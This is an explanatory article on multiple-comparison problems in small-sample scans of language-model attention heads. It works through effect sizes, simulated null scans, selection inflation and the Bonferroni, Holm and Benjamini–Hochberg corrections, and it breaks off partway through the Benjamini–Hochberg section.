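# Multiple comparisons and false discoveries in small-sample scans of attention heads

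## What a scan of attention heads measures

A scan of attention heads searches these internal parts of a language model for one that behaves differently in two groups of outputs, such as correct and wrong answers. Researchers run these scans to learn where a model handles some kind of information, or to build a detector that flags bad answers from the model's internal activity alone. Testing thousands of heads takes little compute, but labelled answers are harder to obtain, and a researcher may have only a few dozen. This creates the multiple comparisons problem, in which running enough tests on one small data set will turn up some differences that are due to chance.

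John Tukey and other statisticians worked on the problem of multiple comparisons in the 1950s. It became pressing again in the 1990s, when geneticists began to measure thousands of genes at once in a handful of people. A scan of attention heads also involves many measurements and few cases.

### Heads and the numbers computed from them

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, each containing several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head scores the relevance of that token and each earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on a weighted average of the information at those positions.

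Some heads have functions that a person can recognise. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of translation models, describes heads that put their largest weight on a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time, and others that attend to the rarest word in the sentence. But a given head may not have such a clear function, and nobody can inspect thousands of heads by eye for every answer.

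Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, so L14H9 is head 9 of layer 14. GPT-2 small, the subject of Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024, and the largest has 126 layers of 128, or 16,128.

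Newer designs complicate the count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers of 128 heads, or 7,808 heads, but these attend largely to compressed entries that each stand for several tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Other models mix ordinary attention with different kinds of layer. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a Qwen3.8 model from August 2026 that has three layers of another type for every layer of full attention, so only about a quarter of its layers have an ordinary attention map to scan.

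On a single answer, a head's weights fill a large grid with one row per token. To compare answers, a researcher has to boil the grid down to one number, the per-head statistic. Entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention, is a popular choice. If a token's weights over T positions are a₁ to a_T, its normalised entropy is

−(a₁ log a₁ + … + a_T log a_T) / log T

*Counting on Thinking* (2026) uses normalized entropy, which runs from 0, when all the attention falls on one position, to 1, when it spreads evenly. A head that puts 0.97 of its weight on one of four tokens and 0.01 on each of the others scores about 0.12. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier et al., 2026) uses a related measure, one minus the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.06 in the same example and 0.75 for an even spread over four tokens. It averages this measure over the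 tokens of a section of text, such as the answer, to get one value per head.

Researchers can compute many statistics from a head's attention. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) computes the lookback ratio, the share of a token's attention that goes to earlier tokens, for every layer and head. Researchers could also record the average of the largest attention weight, or treat the tokens as points in a network, with the attention between two tokens as the strength of their link. The algebraic connectivity of that network (the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix) is close to zero when the tokens nearly split into separate groups. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) associates low values with hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or unsupported.

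These five statistics give 5,120 comparisons across the 1,024 heads of the small Llama 3 model, all from the same set of answers. The comparisons overlap considerably because several of the statistics measure spread. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (Van Dijk, 2026) uses another measure of spread, the divergence of a head's attention from an even distribution. For a fixed number of positions T, this equals log T minus the ordinary entropy, so including it in a scan that already measures entropy would add 1,024 comparisons but hardly any new information.

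### One comparison

Suppose a researcher has 40 answers to factual questions, 20 labelled correct and 20 labelled wrong, and computes the normalised entropy of L14H9 on each. The entropy averages 0.60 on the wrong answers and 0.52 on the correct ones.

Whether a gap of 0.08 is large depends on how much the numbers vary from answer to answer. Cohen's d, the usual effect size for two groups, divides the gap by the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread within the two groups:

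d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here M₁ and M₂ are the group means, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of answers. If s is 0.16, then d is 0.5, so the two means lie half a standard deviation apart. The psychologist Jacob Cohen called a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these benchmarks are arbitrary and that it is better to compare an effect with those found in related research.

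Papers on detectors usually report the AUROC instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. With wrong answers as the positives, the researcher can pair each of the 20 wrong answers with each of the 20 correct ones and calculate the fraction of the 400 pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher entropy. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a d of 0.5 becomes about 0.64, or 255 of the 400 pairs. Counting the pairs is safer than converting from d, because Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (*Not normal*, 2026) found in simulations that the conversion could be badly biased when the data were skewed or the groups had unequal spread.

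An AUROC of 0.36 separates the groups as well as 0.64 does, with the direction reversed. A researcher who accepts either direction therefore has two ways to find an effect at every head in a scan. Ostmeier and colleagues fix the direction in advance by predicting that higher entropy goes with wrong answers. The reasoning in van Dijk allows either direction, since a model might spread its attention when it lacks knowledge, or focus it sharply on a misleading token.

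These figures don't show whether the gap is more than luck. To test that, the researcher sets up a null hypothesis, which here is that L14H9 has the same average entropy on correct and wrong answers in general, beyond these 40. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Readers often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

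With 20 answers per group, the standard error of the difference is √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.316 standard deviations. Dividing a d of 0.5, which Cohen's benchmarks count as medium, by 0.316 gives a t-statistic of 1.58 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.12. For a head with no signal, 95% of such samples would give a d within 0.316 × 2.02 of zero, or about ±0.64, where 2.02 comes from the t-distribution with 38 degrees of freedom. On the AUROC scale, this range is roughly 0.33 to 0.67. A medium effect is therefore well within the range of ordinary noise, and one in twenty heads with no signal will fall outside that range.

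The usual small-sample adjustment does not help much with this. As Lakens explains, d computed from a sample slightly overestimates the true effect, and a corrected version, Hedges' g, multiplies it by 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9). For 40 answers, this reduces d by 2%, from 0.50 to 0.49. The formula assumes a single comparison that nobody chose for its size, so it does not correct for selection inflation, the upward bias in an estimate that a researcher reports because it was the largest of many. Selection inflation can be far larger than the bias the formula corrects.

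### Error rates for many comparisons

A researcher who makes many comparisons has to decide which mistakes to count and over what set of tests, called the family. For the scan above, the natural family is all 5,120 comparisons, because any of them could have supplied the headline result. It is still 5,120 if the researcher reports only entropy in the paper. If the researcher also tried averaging separately over the question, the model's written reasoning and the answer, the family grows to 15,360.

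Let m be the number of tests in the family, R the number that the researcher declares to be findings, and V the number of those that are false positives. The researcher knows m and R but never sees V. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive:

FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

If all the null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, running m tests at a threshold α gives a family-wise error rate of 1 − (1 − α)^m. At the usual α of 0.05, this is 99.4% for 100 tests. Tests on real heads are not independent, so the formula is only a guide. Even without independence, the expected number of false positives is α times the number of true null hypotheses, so 5,120 comparisons with no real signal would yield about 256 false positives at α = 0.05.

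The false discovery rate is more forgiving. It is the expected share of false positives among the declared findings:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when there are no findings. If a researcher reports 50 heads as findings and two are false, the false share is 4%. That may be acceptable for a list of candidates to study further, but it is a failure by the family-wise standard, under which any false positive counts as a failure. When no head carries a signal, the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, because every finding is then false.

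Neither rate measures the size of an effect. Some procedures keep each rate below a chosen level, but a head that passes one of them can still have an inflated d.

### What a scan is supposed to show

Researchers use scans to support different claims, the weakest of which is that at least one head carries a signal. They can support it without identifying which heads are responsible, by showing that the results as a whole are more extreme than chance would produce. For instance, *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) compared hallucinated with other answers and found p-values below 0.05 for 91% of heads on one statistic. Chance alone would give about 5% on average. Correlation between heads makes that comparison less clear-cut, but an excess this large is hard to attribute to chance.

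A claim about a named head, such as that L14H9 tracks whether an answer is wrong, needs stronger evidence, which must single out L14H9 from the other heads that might have ranked first. Even then, the claim is only that the head's statistic correlates with the label. Huang ranks what can be shown about a head from lowest to highest: correlation, decodability (whether one can predict the label from the head), the effect of intervening on the head, a causal contribution specific to the task, and an account of the head's mechanism. A difference in average entropy shows only correlation.

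Other researchers care mainly about prediction, and claim that a detector built from chosen heads will work on new outputs. They need to test the detector on held-out data, meaning labelled answers that were not used to choose the heads, the statistic, the direction or the threshold. *Counting on Thinking* follows this rule for a related purpose, using separate blocks of conversations for selecting heads and for evaluation so that no trial is used for both.

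A detector can work even if no particular head is important. When van Dijk removed the 50 heads with the largest weights in a detector of wrong answers, its AUROC on one set of trivia questions went from 0.858 to 0.872. Van Dijk concludes that many correlated heads share the signal. A head can also carry a real signal and still make a poor detector. If its true d is 0.3, its AUROC under the normal model is only 0.58. Ostmeier and colleagues avoided choosing heads by averaging their statistic over all of them, in a direction fixed beforehand. Their average AUROC across five models and five data sets was 0.736, which may have other limitations but was not inflated by selecting the head that happened to score best.

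### Pilots and confirmatory tests

A pilot is a small first study that produces a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. A scan of 5,120 comparisons on 40 answers is a reasonable pilot, and it is fine to try many statistics at this stage. A confirmatory test uses new data, and the researcher fixes the hypothesis, the analysis and the criterion for success before looking at that data. If L14H9 came top in the pilot, the researcher might reduce the family to one test by predicting only that the head's normalised entropy, averaged over the answer, will be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones in a new sample, with a p-value below 0.05 in a two-sided t-test.

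Researchers also have to decide in the plan how many answers to collect. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size, and Lakens gives 0.80 as the generally accepted minimum. Detecting a true d of 0.5 with that probability takes about 64 answers per group. With 20 per group, the probability is only about one in three. A researcher who bases the sample size on the inflated d from the pilot will collect too few answers, and may then mistake a failure to detect the effect for evidence against it.

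Huang provides an example of these stages. Huang switched off each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn and measured how much worse the model became at a simple copying task. Before computing any effect, Huang split 200 examples in half, using one half to choose the five most influential heads and the other to evaluate them. The effect of those heads on copying persisted in the second half. The first run gave only suggestive evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.078). Huang then committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 examples. The effect on copying persisted, but the difference between the tasks shrank by more than half and its p-value rose to 0.274.

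## A simulated scan with no signal in it

A simulation is the easiest way to see how large selection inflation can get, because we know the true effect of every head. The simulated scan makes 5,120 comparisons on 40 answers, but it replaces the real measurements with random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each statistic on each answer. It labels 20 of the answers A at random and the other 20 B. The numbers have no connection to the labels, so every true d is zero. For simplicity, the 5,120 columns of numbers are also independent of one another at first, unlike those from real heads.

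A laptop can run this scan in seconds, but the t-distribution gives the typical results without running it.

### How large the best result is

With n answers in each group, dividing the difference between the two means by its standard error gives

t = (M₁ − M₂) / (s√(2/n)) = d × √(n/2)

For n = 20, t is 3.162 times d, and a statistic passes the 0.05 threshold if its absolute d is above 0.64. On average, 256 statistics will pass by chance, and 95% of such scans will have between about 225 and 287 passes. About 80 statistics will have an absolute d above 0.8, Cohen's benchmark for a large effect, and about 16 will have one above 1.

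To estimate the best result, find the value that only one statistic in 5,120 should exceed:

P(|t| > x) = 1/5,120 ≈ 0.000195

With 38 degrees of freedom, x is 4.12, so d is 4.12/3.162, or 1.30. At least one statistic exceeds this value in 63% of scans, so the largest d in a scan is typically a little higher, with a median of 1.34 and a mean of 1.36. It falls between 1.19 and 1.61 in 90% of scans.

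Under the normal model, a d of 1.30 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.82, and 1.34 to 0.83. Both are higher than the average AUROC of 0.736 that Ostmeier and colleagues reported for a detector on real answers. The top head would have a p-value of about 0.0002, and the usual 95% confidence interval for its d would run from roughly 0.6 to 2.0, even though the true value is zero. The formulas for the p-value and interval, like Hedges' correction, assume that the head was not chosen for its large d. Over repeated sets of 40 new answers, the same head's d would average zero.

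Economists know this effect from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and pay too much. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula. If N judgments of equally good items differ only in their random error, the highest one is too high on average by the standard deviation of the error times the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. In the simulated scan, the error in d has a standard deviation of 0.316. The researcher accepts a difference in either direction, so N is effectively 10,240 and the expected maximum is about 3.86. The product is 1.22, somewhat below the mean of 1.36. The formula treats the spread of each statistic as known, but the researcher has to estimate it from 40 answers, and a statistic whose spread is underestimated gets a larger d.

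### More labels help more than fewer heads

The table below gives the typical best d, calculated in the same way, for different sample sizes and numbers of independent comparisons. Every true effect is still zero.

| Answers per group | 500 comparisons | 5,120 comparisons | 51,200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.61 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| 40 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
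| 200 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

With 20 answers per group, making ten times as many comparisons raises the best d by only about 0.24, because the tails of the normal distribution shrink very quickly, roughly as e^(−x²/2), and those of the t-distribution shrink nearly as fast. Near the top of the scan, raising the threshold for d by 0.1 cuts the expected number of comparisons that exceed it by a factor of about 2.6. The maximum of m normal variables therefore grows roughly as √(2 log m), which is very slow once m is in the thousands.

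This also means a researcher gains little by scanning fewer heads. Dropping nine-tenths of the 5,120 comparisons would lower the typical best d from 1.30 to 1.05, while doubling the number of labelled answers instead would lower it to 0.87. To halve it to 0.65, the researcher could label about 69 answers per group instead of 20, or keep only about 22 comparisons.

More labels help because they shrink the noise in every statistic at once, in proportion to 1/√n. *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives this for the simplest case, in which an experimenter reports the better of two options whose true means are equal. If the two measurements are independent and normal with variances σ₁² and σ₂², the better one overstates its true mean on average by

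√((σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2πn))

For two heads with no signal and a direction fixed in advance, the expected best d is about 0.18 with 20 answers per group and 0.09 with 80. In the table, the best d falls slightly faster than 1/√n at small sample sizes, because the tails of the t-distribution also get lighter as the sample grows.

A second advantage of more labels is that they do not shrink a real effect. With 20 answers per group, the largest of 5,120 noise statistics is far above a true d of 0.5. At about 115 per group the two are equal, and at 200 the real effect is clearly larger.

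### Correlated heads

In a real scan, the statistics overlap, and heads in neighbouring layers may respond to the same features of an answer. If one statistic happens to separate the labels, similar ones will tend to as well.

Suppose the 5,120 statistics behave like 500 independent ones, as they would if they came in groups of about ten near-copies. The typical best d is then 1.05, and the AUROC is about 0.77. That is lower than 0.82, but a reader could still easily mistake it for a discovery. The figure of 500 is only an illustration, since the effective number depends on the model, the statistics and the answers. A researcher can avoid guessing it by shuffling the real labels and repeating the scan.

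The expected number of p-values below 0.05 is still 256, but the standard deviation is about 50 rather than 16. A scan with no signal could easily produce 330 such results, and they would probably cluster, since near-copies pass the threshold together. A researcher who found ten related heads with similar differences might think they confirmed one another, although they would be closer to a single chance result than to ten independent ones.

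### Adding one real effect

If one of the 5,120 statistics has a true d of 0.5 and the rest are independent noise, that statistic will rank first in only about 1% of scans with 20 answers per group. In the version with 500 effective comparisons, this rises to about 5%. The top head is therefore a false lead in most scans, even though there is a real signal to find.

A strict threshold keeps out most false leads. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, requires a p-value below about 0.00001 here. This corresponds to a t of 5.10 and an observed d of 1.61. But a head with a true d of 0.5 has only about a 1 in 800 chance of passing, and even one with a true d of 1 has only about a 5% chance.

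If the head with a true d of 0.5 passes, the researcher will report a d of at least 1.61, more than three times the true value. The average reported d is about 3.5 times the true value. If the researcher had tested only this head at the ordinary 0.05 threshold, it would have passed about a third of the time, with d overstated about 1.7-fold on average. The correction reduces false positives but makes the reported effect sizes less accurate.

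Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. They imagine repeating a study many times with the same design, keep only the statistically significant results, and divide the average absolute estimate by the true effect:

exaggeration ratio = E(|estimate|, given that it is significant) / true effect

They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign. If the estimates are normally distributed and the study has 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power drops below about 50%, and wrong signs become common below about 10%.

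One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a 2013 study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035. Polls had moved by only 7 points during the campaign, so they took 2 points as the upper end of what was plausible. With a true difference of 2 points and a standard error of 8.1 points, the study's power was 6%. A significant result would have a 24% chance of having the wrong sign and would overstate the size of the difference 9.7-fold on average.

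In a small study, only a large estimate can be significant, whatever the true effect is. Researchers sometimes overlook this and reason that an effect must be strong if it is significant in such a small study. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* discusses this as the fallacy that "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger". If the researcher then uses the large estimate to calculate the study's power, the study will seem to have been large enough. Gelman and Carlin avoid this by taking the assumed effect from outside the data, for instance from earlier studies of similar effects. That is difficult for attention heads, where there may be little earlier work, so it makes sense to try a range of assumed effects.

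Low power is common in other fields that measure many things in few subjects. *Power-up* reexamines an influential and much-debated estimate that the median neuroscience study had 21% power. If the estimates were normally distributed, 21% power would imply an exaggeration ratio of about 2.2, before any selection among thousands of measurements.

### Many weak effects

The true signal may also be weak and spread across a model. Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni (2017), in *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, studied this possibility in brain scans, which measure activity in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. They simulated a slice of 4,713 voxels, close to the number of comparisons in the scan above, and looked for correlations between brain activity and a behavioural trait. In one version, about 72% of the voxels had weak correlations with the trait, from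 0.05 to 0.14. In the other, 3.8% had strong correlations, from 0.61 to 0.80.

They then drew random samples of 10 to 150 people from a simulated population of 10,000. When the effects were weak and widespread, the average chance of detecting any given effect was below 9% even with 150 people. But they searched so many voxels that they detected at least one effect in every sample. Small samples from this population showed a few isolated spots with seemingly strong correlations, so they looked much like samples from the population with strong, local effects. Cremers and colleagues also point out that a stricter correction for multiple comparisons makes researchers overestimate significant effects even more.

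They found a similar pattern in real scans of 485 people. In the full group, the strongest correlation between brain activity and agreeableness, a personality trait, was 0.25. Random subsamples of 30 people showed much stronger correlations, and almost never in the same places.

The same thing could happen with attention heads. Suppose that each of the 5,120 statistics has a true d of 0.2, all in the same direction. With 20 answers per group, about 480 would have p-values below 0.05, compared with 256 if there were no signal. On average, only 0.28 would pass the Bonferroni threshold, so most scans would find nothing and some would find a single head. A researcher who found one would report a d at least eight times the true value, and might describe that head as the place where the model represents its errors, although every other head carried just as much information.

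### How to describe the exaggeration

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by Lakens and colleagues, accepts that selecting significant results inflates effect sizes, but instead of the exaggeration ratio it recommends reporting either the critical effect size (the smallest estimate that could have been significant) or an estimate adjusted for the bias. In Lakens (2025), *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, Gelman replies that he still recommends using Type S and M calculations regularly when designing studies, though he rarely uses them himself because he seldom selects results by statistical significance.

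Computing the critical effect size for a scan requires no guess about the true effect. With 5,120 tests and 20 answers per group, it is 1.61, so any head that passes will have an observed d of at least 1.61. The exaggeration ratio is more informative, but only if the assumed true effect is reasonable. The ratio is about 3.5 for a true d of 0.5 and at least 8 for a true d of 0.2, and the scan gives little help in choosing between those two true effects.

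### Bounds that do not assume normal noise

The calculations so far assume normally distributed measurements, and most also assume independence. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove limits on selection inflation that hold whatever the shape of the noise distribution. Suppose M candidates each have an unbiased but noisy score, and V is the sum of the noise variances. On average, the best score overstates the true value of the best candidate by at most c√V, where c depends on how the noise in different scores is related. Each value of c is the smallest that always holds under its assumption about the noise, and they verified the proofs by computer.

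The last column of the table below applies these limits to a small case, in which a researcher fixes one head and the direction in advance, then tries five statistics on that head. The noise in each d has a variance of about 0.1, so V is 0.5.

| Assumption about the noise | c | Largest average inflation of d |
|---|---|---|
| None | √((M − 1)/M) | 0.63 |
| No two scores negatively correlated | (M − 1)/M | 0.57 |
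| Independent | √((M − 1)/(2M)) | 0.45 |
| Independent, with identical distributions | (M − 1)/√(M(2M − 1)) | 0.42 |

Independent normal noise would give 0.37, so these limits are fairly close to a typical value when there are only a few candidates. The researcher has to check which row applies. Entropy and the largest attention weight tend to move in opposite directions, which would rule out every row but the first. Accepting an effect in either direction would also rule out the other rows, because each statistic then enters twice with opposite signs.

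The bounds are of little use for the full scan. For 5,120 independent statistics with a fixed direction, V is 512 and the limit on d is about 16, more than ten times what normal noise would produce. Viakhirev and colleagues warn that the gap between their worst case and normal noise grows roughly as √(M/log M). The bounds would be more useful for choosing among a few final candidates than for searching a whole model.

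They also tested 448 set-ups in which someone picks the best of several language-model configurations or classifiers. In one, they chose among eight configurations of a language model with a budget of 64 test questions. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score was 3.09 percentage points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each configuration had its own eight questions, the gap was 18.87 points. Sharing the questions gives each configuration more of them and cancels some of the luck, since an easy set raises every score together. A scan of attention heads already computes every statistic on the same answers, so rearranging them cannot reduce the overestimate further.

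### Comparisons that nobody counts

The 5,120 comparisons are only the ones the researcher plans to make. A real scan involves other choices, many of which never appear in a paper. The researcher might measure attention at the last token of the question, at the last token of the answer, or across the whole answer, using either the average or the maximum over its tokens. They could also word the prompt in several ways, and might have reason to leave out refusals or very short answers.

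Three positions, two ways of combining tokens, three prompts and two exclusion rules make 36 versions of the analysis, or 184,320 comparisons. If these were independent, the typical best d with no signal would rise from 1.30 to 1.67. The real increase would be smaller because the versions overlap heavily.

Hidden choices do more damage when the declared family is small. Suppose a researcher tests only L14H9, but tries all 36 versions and reports the best. If the versions were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 84%, and the typical best d would be 0.72. Overlap between the versions would lower both figures, but the reader would see only one test of one head and have no reason to suspect a raised false-positive rate or an inflated effect size.

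Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how choices like these change the false positive rate in simulated experiments with no real effect. They started with two groups of 20, the same size as in the scan here, and counted how often at least one analysis gave a p-value below 0.05. The rate rose from 5% to 9.5% when a researcher could choose between two related outcome measures or their average. It was 7.7% when they could add ten more observations to each group if the first test was not significant, 11.7% when they could adjust for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four kinds of flexibility, the rate was 60.7%.

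The second of these choices is easy to make with language models, since a researcher can usually label a few more answers when a result looks close. In another simulation, Simmons and colleagues started with ten observations per group and tested again each time they added one observation to each group, up to 50 per group. This produced a false positive 22% of the time.

They also ran a real experiment to show how far this can go. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After the researchers adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the students who had heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.04).

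The direction of an effect is another easily overlooked choice. A researcher who expected higher entropy on wrong answers can easily find a reason for lower entropy instead. If the researcher chooses the direction of a one-sided test to match the data, the false positive rate doubles to 10%, and the scan with no signal yields 512 apparent findings instead of 256.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that even a single test can have a multiple comparisons problem if the researcher would have chosen a different one had the data come out differently. For example, if a model spreads its attention when it lacks knowledge, the effect could show up in the question or the answer, or only in long answers. A researcher who sees a difference in long answers and tests only those has run one test. With other data, the same researcher might have tested short answers and found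 an equally good reason for doing so.

Gelman and Loken argue that a study can be criticised for tests nobody ran, because a p-value is itself a claim about data nobody collected. It gives the probability of a result at least this extreme in repetitions of the study, so calculating it requires knowing what the researcher would have done in those repetitions. Gelman and Loken often let the data guide their own analyses, and they do not think other researchers should stop doing so. They also say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and precise measurements. A scan of 40 answers has at most one of these three, and the researcher does not know in advance whether it has even that one.

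## The dead salmon and the standard corrections

The best-known demonstration of the multiple comparisons problem comes from brain imaging. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues ran a standard functional MRI experiment on a dead salmon. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity, in thousands of voxels at once.

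The researchers showed the salmon 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to identify the emotion each person was feeling. The photographs came in 12 blocks of 10 seconds, with 12 seconds of rest after each block. They tested whether each voxel's signal was stronger during the photographs than during rest. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a cluster of at least three voxels, a rule similar to those in many published studies.

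They found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. In a 2009 poster on the experiment, Bennett and colleagues reported a total of 16 active voxels out of 8,064. Chance alone would produce about eight p-values below 0.001 in that many tests. The excess of eight is not very surprising, because the researchers had smoothed the images, so neighbouring voxels tended to pass together. They also did not adjust for the similarity between successive images, and leaving out that adjustment can make p-values too small.

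They then repeated the analysis with two corrections. One controlled the false discovery rate. The other controlled the family-wise error rate, using the smoothness of the image to estimate how high a peak chance would produce. No voxel passed either correction at 0.05, or even at 0.25.

Many researchers at the time did not make these corrections. Bennett and colleagues checked fMRI studies from 2008 in five journals and found that 347 of 490, or 71%, had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 studies had. Some researchers corrected only some of the comparisons in a study, depending on the results.

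Researchers who did not correct for multiple comparisons usually relied on a p-value threshold between 0.001 and 0.005 and a minimum cluster size. Bennett and colleagues object that the error rate of this rule is unknown. Researchers applied the same thresholds to searches of 15,000 and 45,000 voxels, although a threshold of 0.001 would give about 15 false positives in the smaller search and 45 in the larger. In an earlier simulation they cite, a threshold of 0.005 with a minimum of 10 voxels found clusters in pure noise almost every time. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher told Science News, in *Trawling the brain*, that "many of the published findings are unlikely to replicate".

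*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar exercise with the language model BERT after randomising its weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several measures of the model's internal activity correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). These correlations were weak, and a correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove them. In other cases, a random network gives results so far above chance that no such correction would remove them. Researchers therefore also have to compare the trained network with a random one.

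### Bonferroni and Holm

Several corrections are in common use, and they can give quite different answers on the same data. Suppose a researcher tests ten heads and gets these p-values:

0.0001, 0.0053, 0.012, 0.019, 0.03, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9

Without a correction, five of the ten heads pass at 0.05. The table below gives the threshold each of four corrections sets for those five. The other five heads have p-values too large to pass under any correction.

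| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 0.0053 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 0.019 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 0.03 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| **Findings** | **1** | **2** | **4** | **1** |

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with α/m, which is 0.05/10 = 0.005 here. Only the smallest p-value passes, and 0.0053 just misses.

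A head with no signal has at most a 0.5% chance of a p-value below 0.005. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false positive among ten heads is at most 5%. This is true however the events are related, so Bonferroni controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence between the tests.

The Bonferroni correction can be much stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. If the ten heads were exact copies of one another, the researcher would really be running one test, and the chance of a false positive would be 0.5% instead of 5%. Bennett and colleagues consider Bonferroni too conservative for most fMRI data because neighbouring voxels carry much of the same information. Shuffling the labels and repeating the scan accounts for this overlap.

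Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, found a way to relax the threshold without weakening the guarantee. The researcher goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, and divides α by the number of tests still remaining:

1. The smallest p-value, 0.0001, is below 0.05/10 = 0.005, so it passes.
2. Nine tests remain, and 0.0053 is below 0.05/9 = 0.0056, so it passes too.
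3. Eight tests remain, and 0.012 is above 0.05/8 = 0.0063, so the researcher stops there and declares two findings.

To see why this is safe, suppose that m₀ of the m heads have no signal. By the same argument as for Bonferroni, there is at least a 95% chance that all of their p-values are above α/m₀. In that case, when the procedure reaches its first no-signal head, every head declared so far has a real effect. At least m₀ tests therefore remain, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. The head's p-value is above that, so it fails and the procedure stops. Like Bonferroni, this works however the p-values depend on one another.

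Holm's method therefore finds everything that Bonferroni finds, and sometimes more, with the same guarantee against false positives. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, suggest that researchers may have neglected it because textbooks present it as a sequence of tests, and they describe how to report it as adjusted p-values instead. For the second head, the adjusted p-value is 0.0053 × 9 = 0.048, which the reader can compare directly with 0.05.

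In a large scan, though, the improvement is tiny. With 5,120 comparisons, declaring ten findings raises Holm's threshold by 0.2%. To double the threshold, the researcher would have to declare half of the comparisons significant.

### Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the chance of even one false positive. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that this is often stricter than a researcher needs and proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead. When someone screens many chemicals for possible drugs, for instance, a few false leads do little harm as long as they don't take up too much of the follow-up work.

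Their procedure again starts by sorting the p-values. For a chosen rate q, the researcher finds the largest rank i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) × q

and declares that head and all those with smaller p-values. With q = 0.05, the fifth p-value, 0.03, is above its threshold of 0.025, but the fourth, 0.019, is below 0.020. The researcher declares four findings.

The rule picks the largest p-value cut-off that keeps the estimated share of false positives among the findings at or below q. If a researcher accepts every p-value up to some cut-off, the expected number of false positives is at most the cut-off times m. A cut-off of 0.019 gives four findings and at most 0.19 expected false positives, so the estimated false share is 0.19/4, or about 4.8%. A cut-off of 0.03 gives five findings and an estimate of 0.3/5, or 6%, which is above q.

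This also means that a p-value can pass even when it is above its own threshold. If the second p-value were 0.011 instead of 0.0053, it would be above its threshold of 0.010, but the researcher would still declare it significant because the fourth p-value passes.

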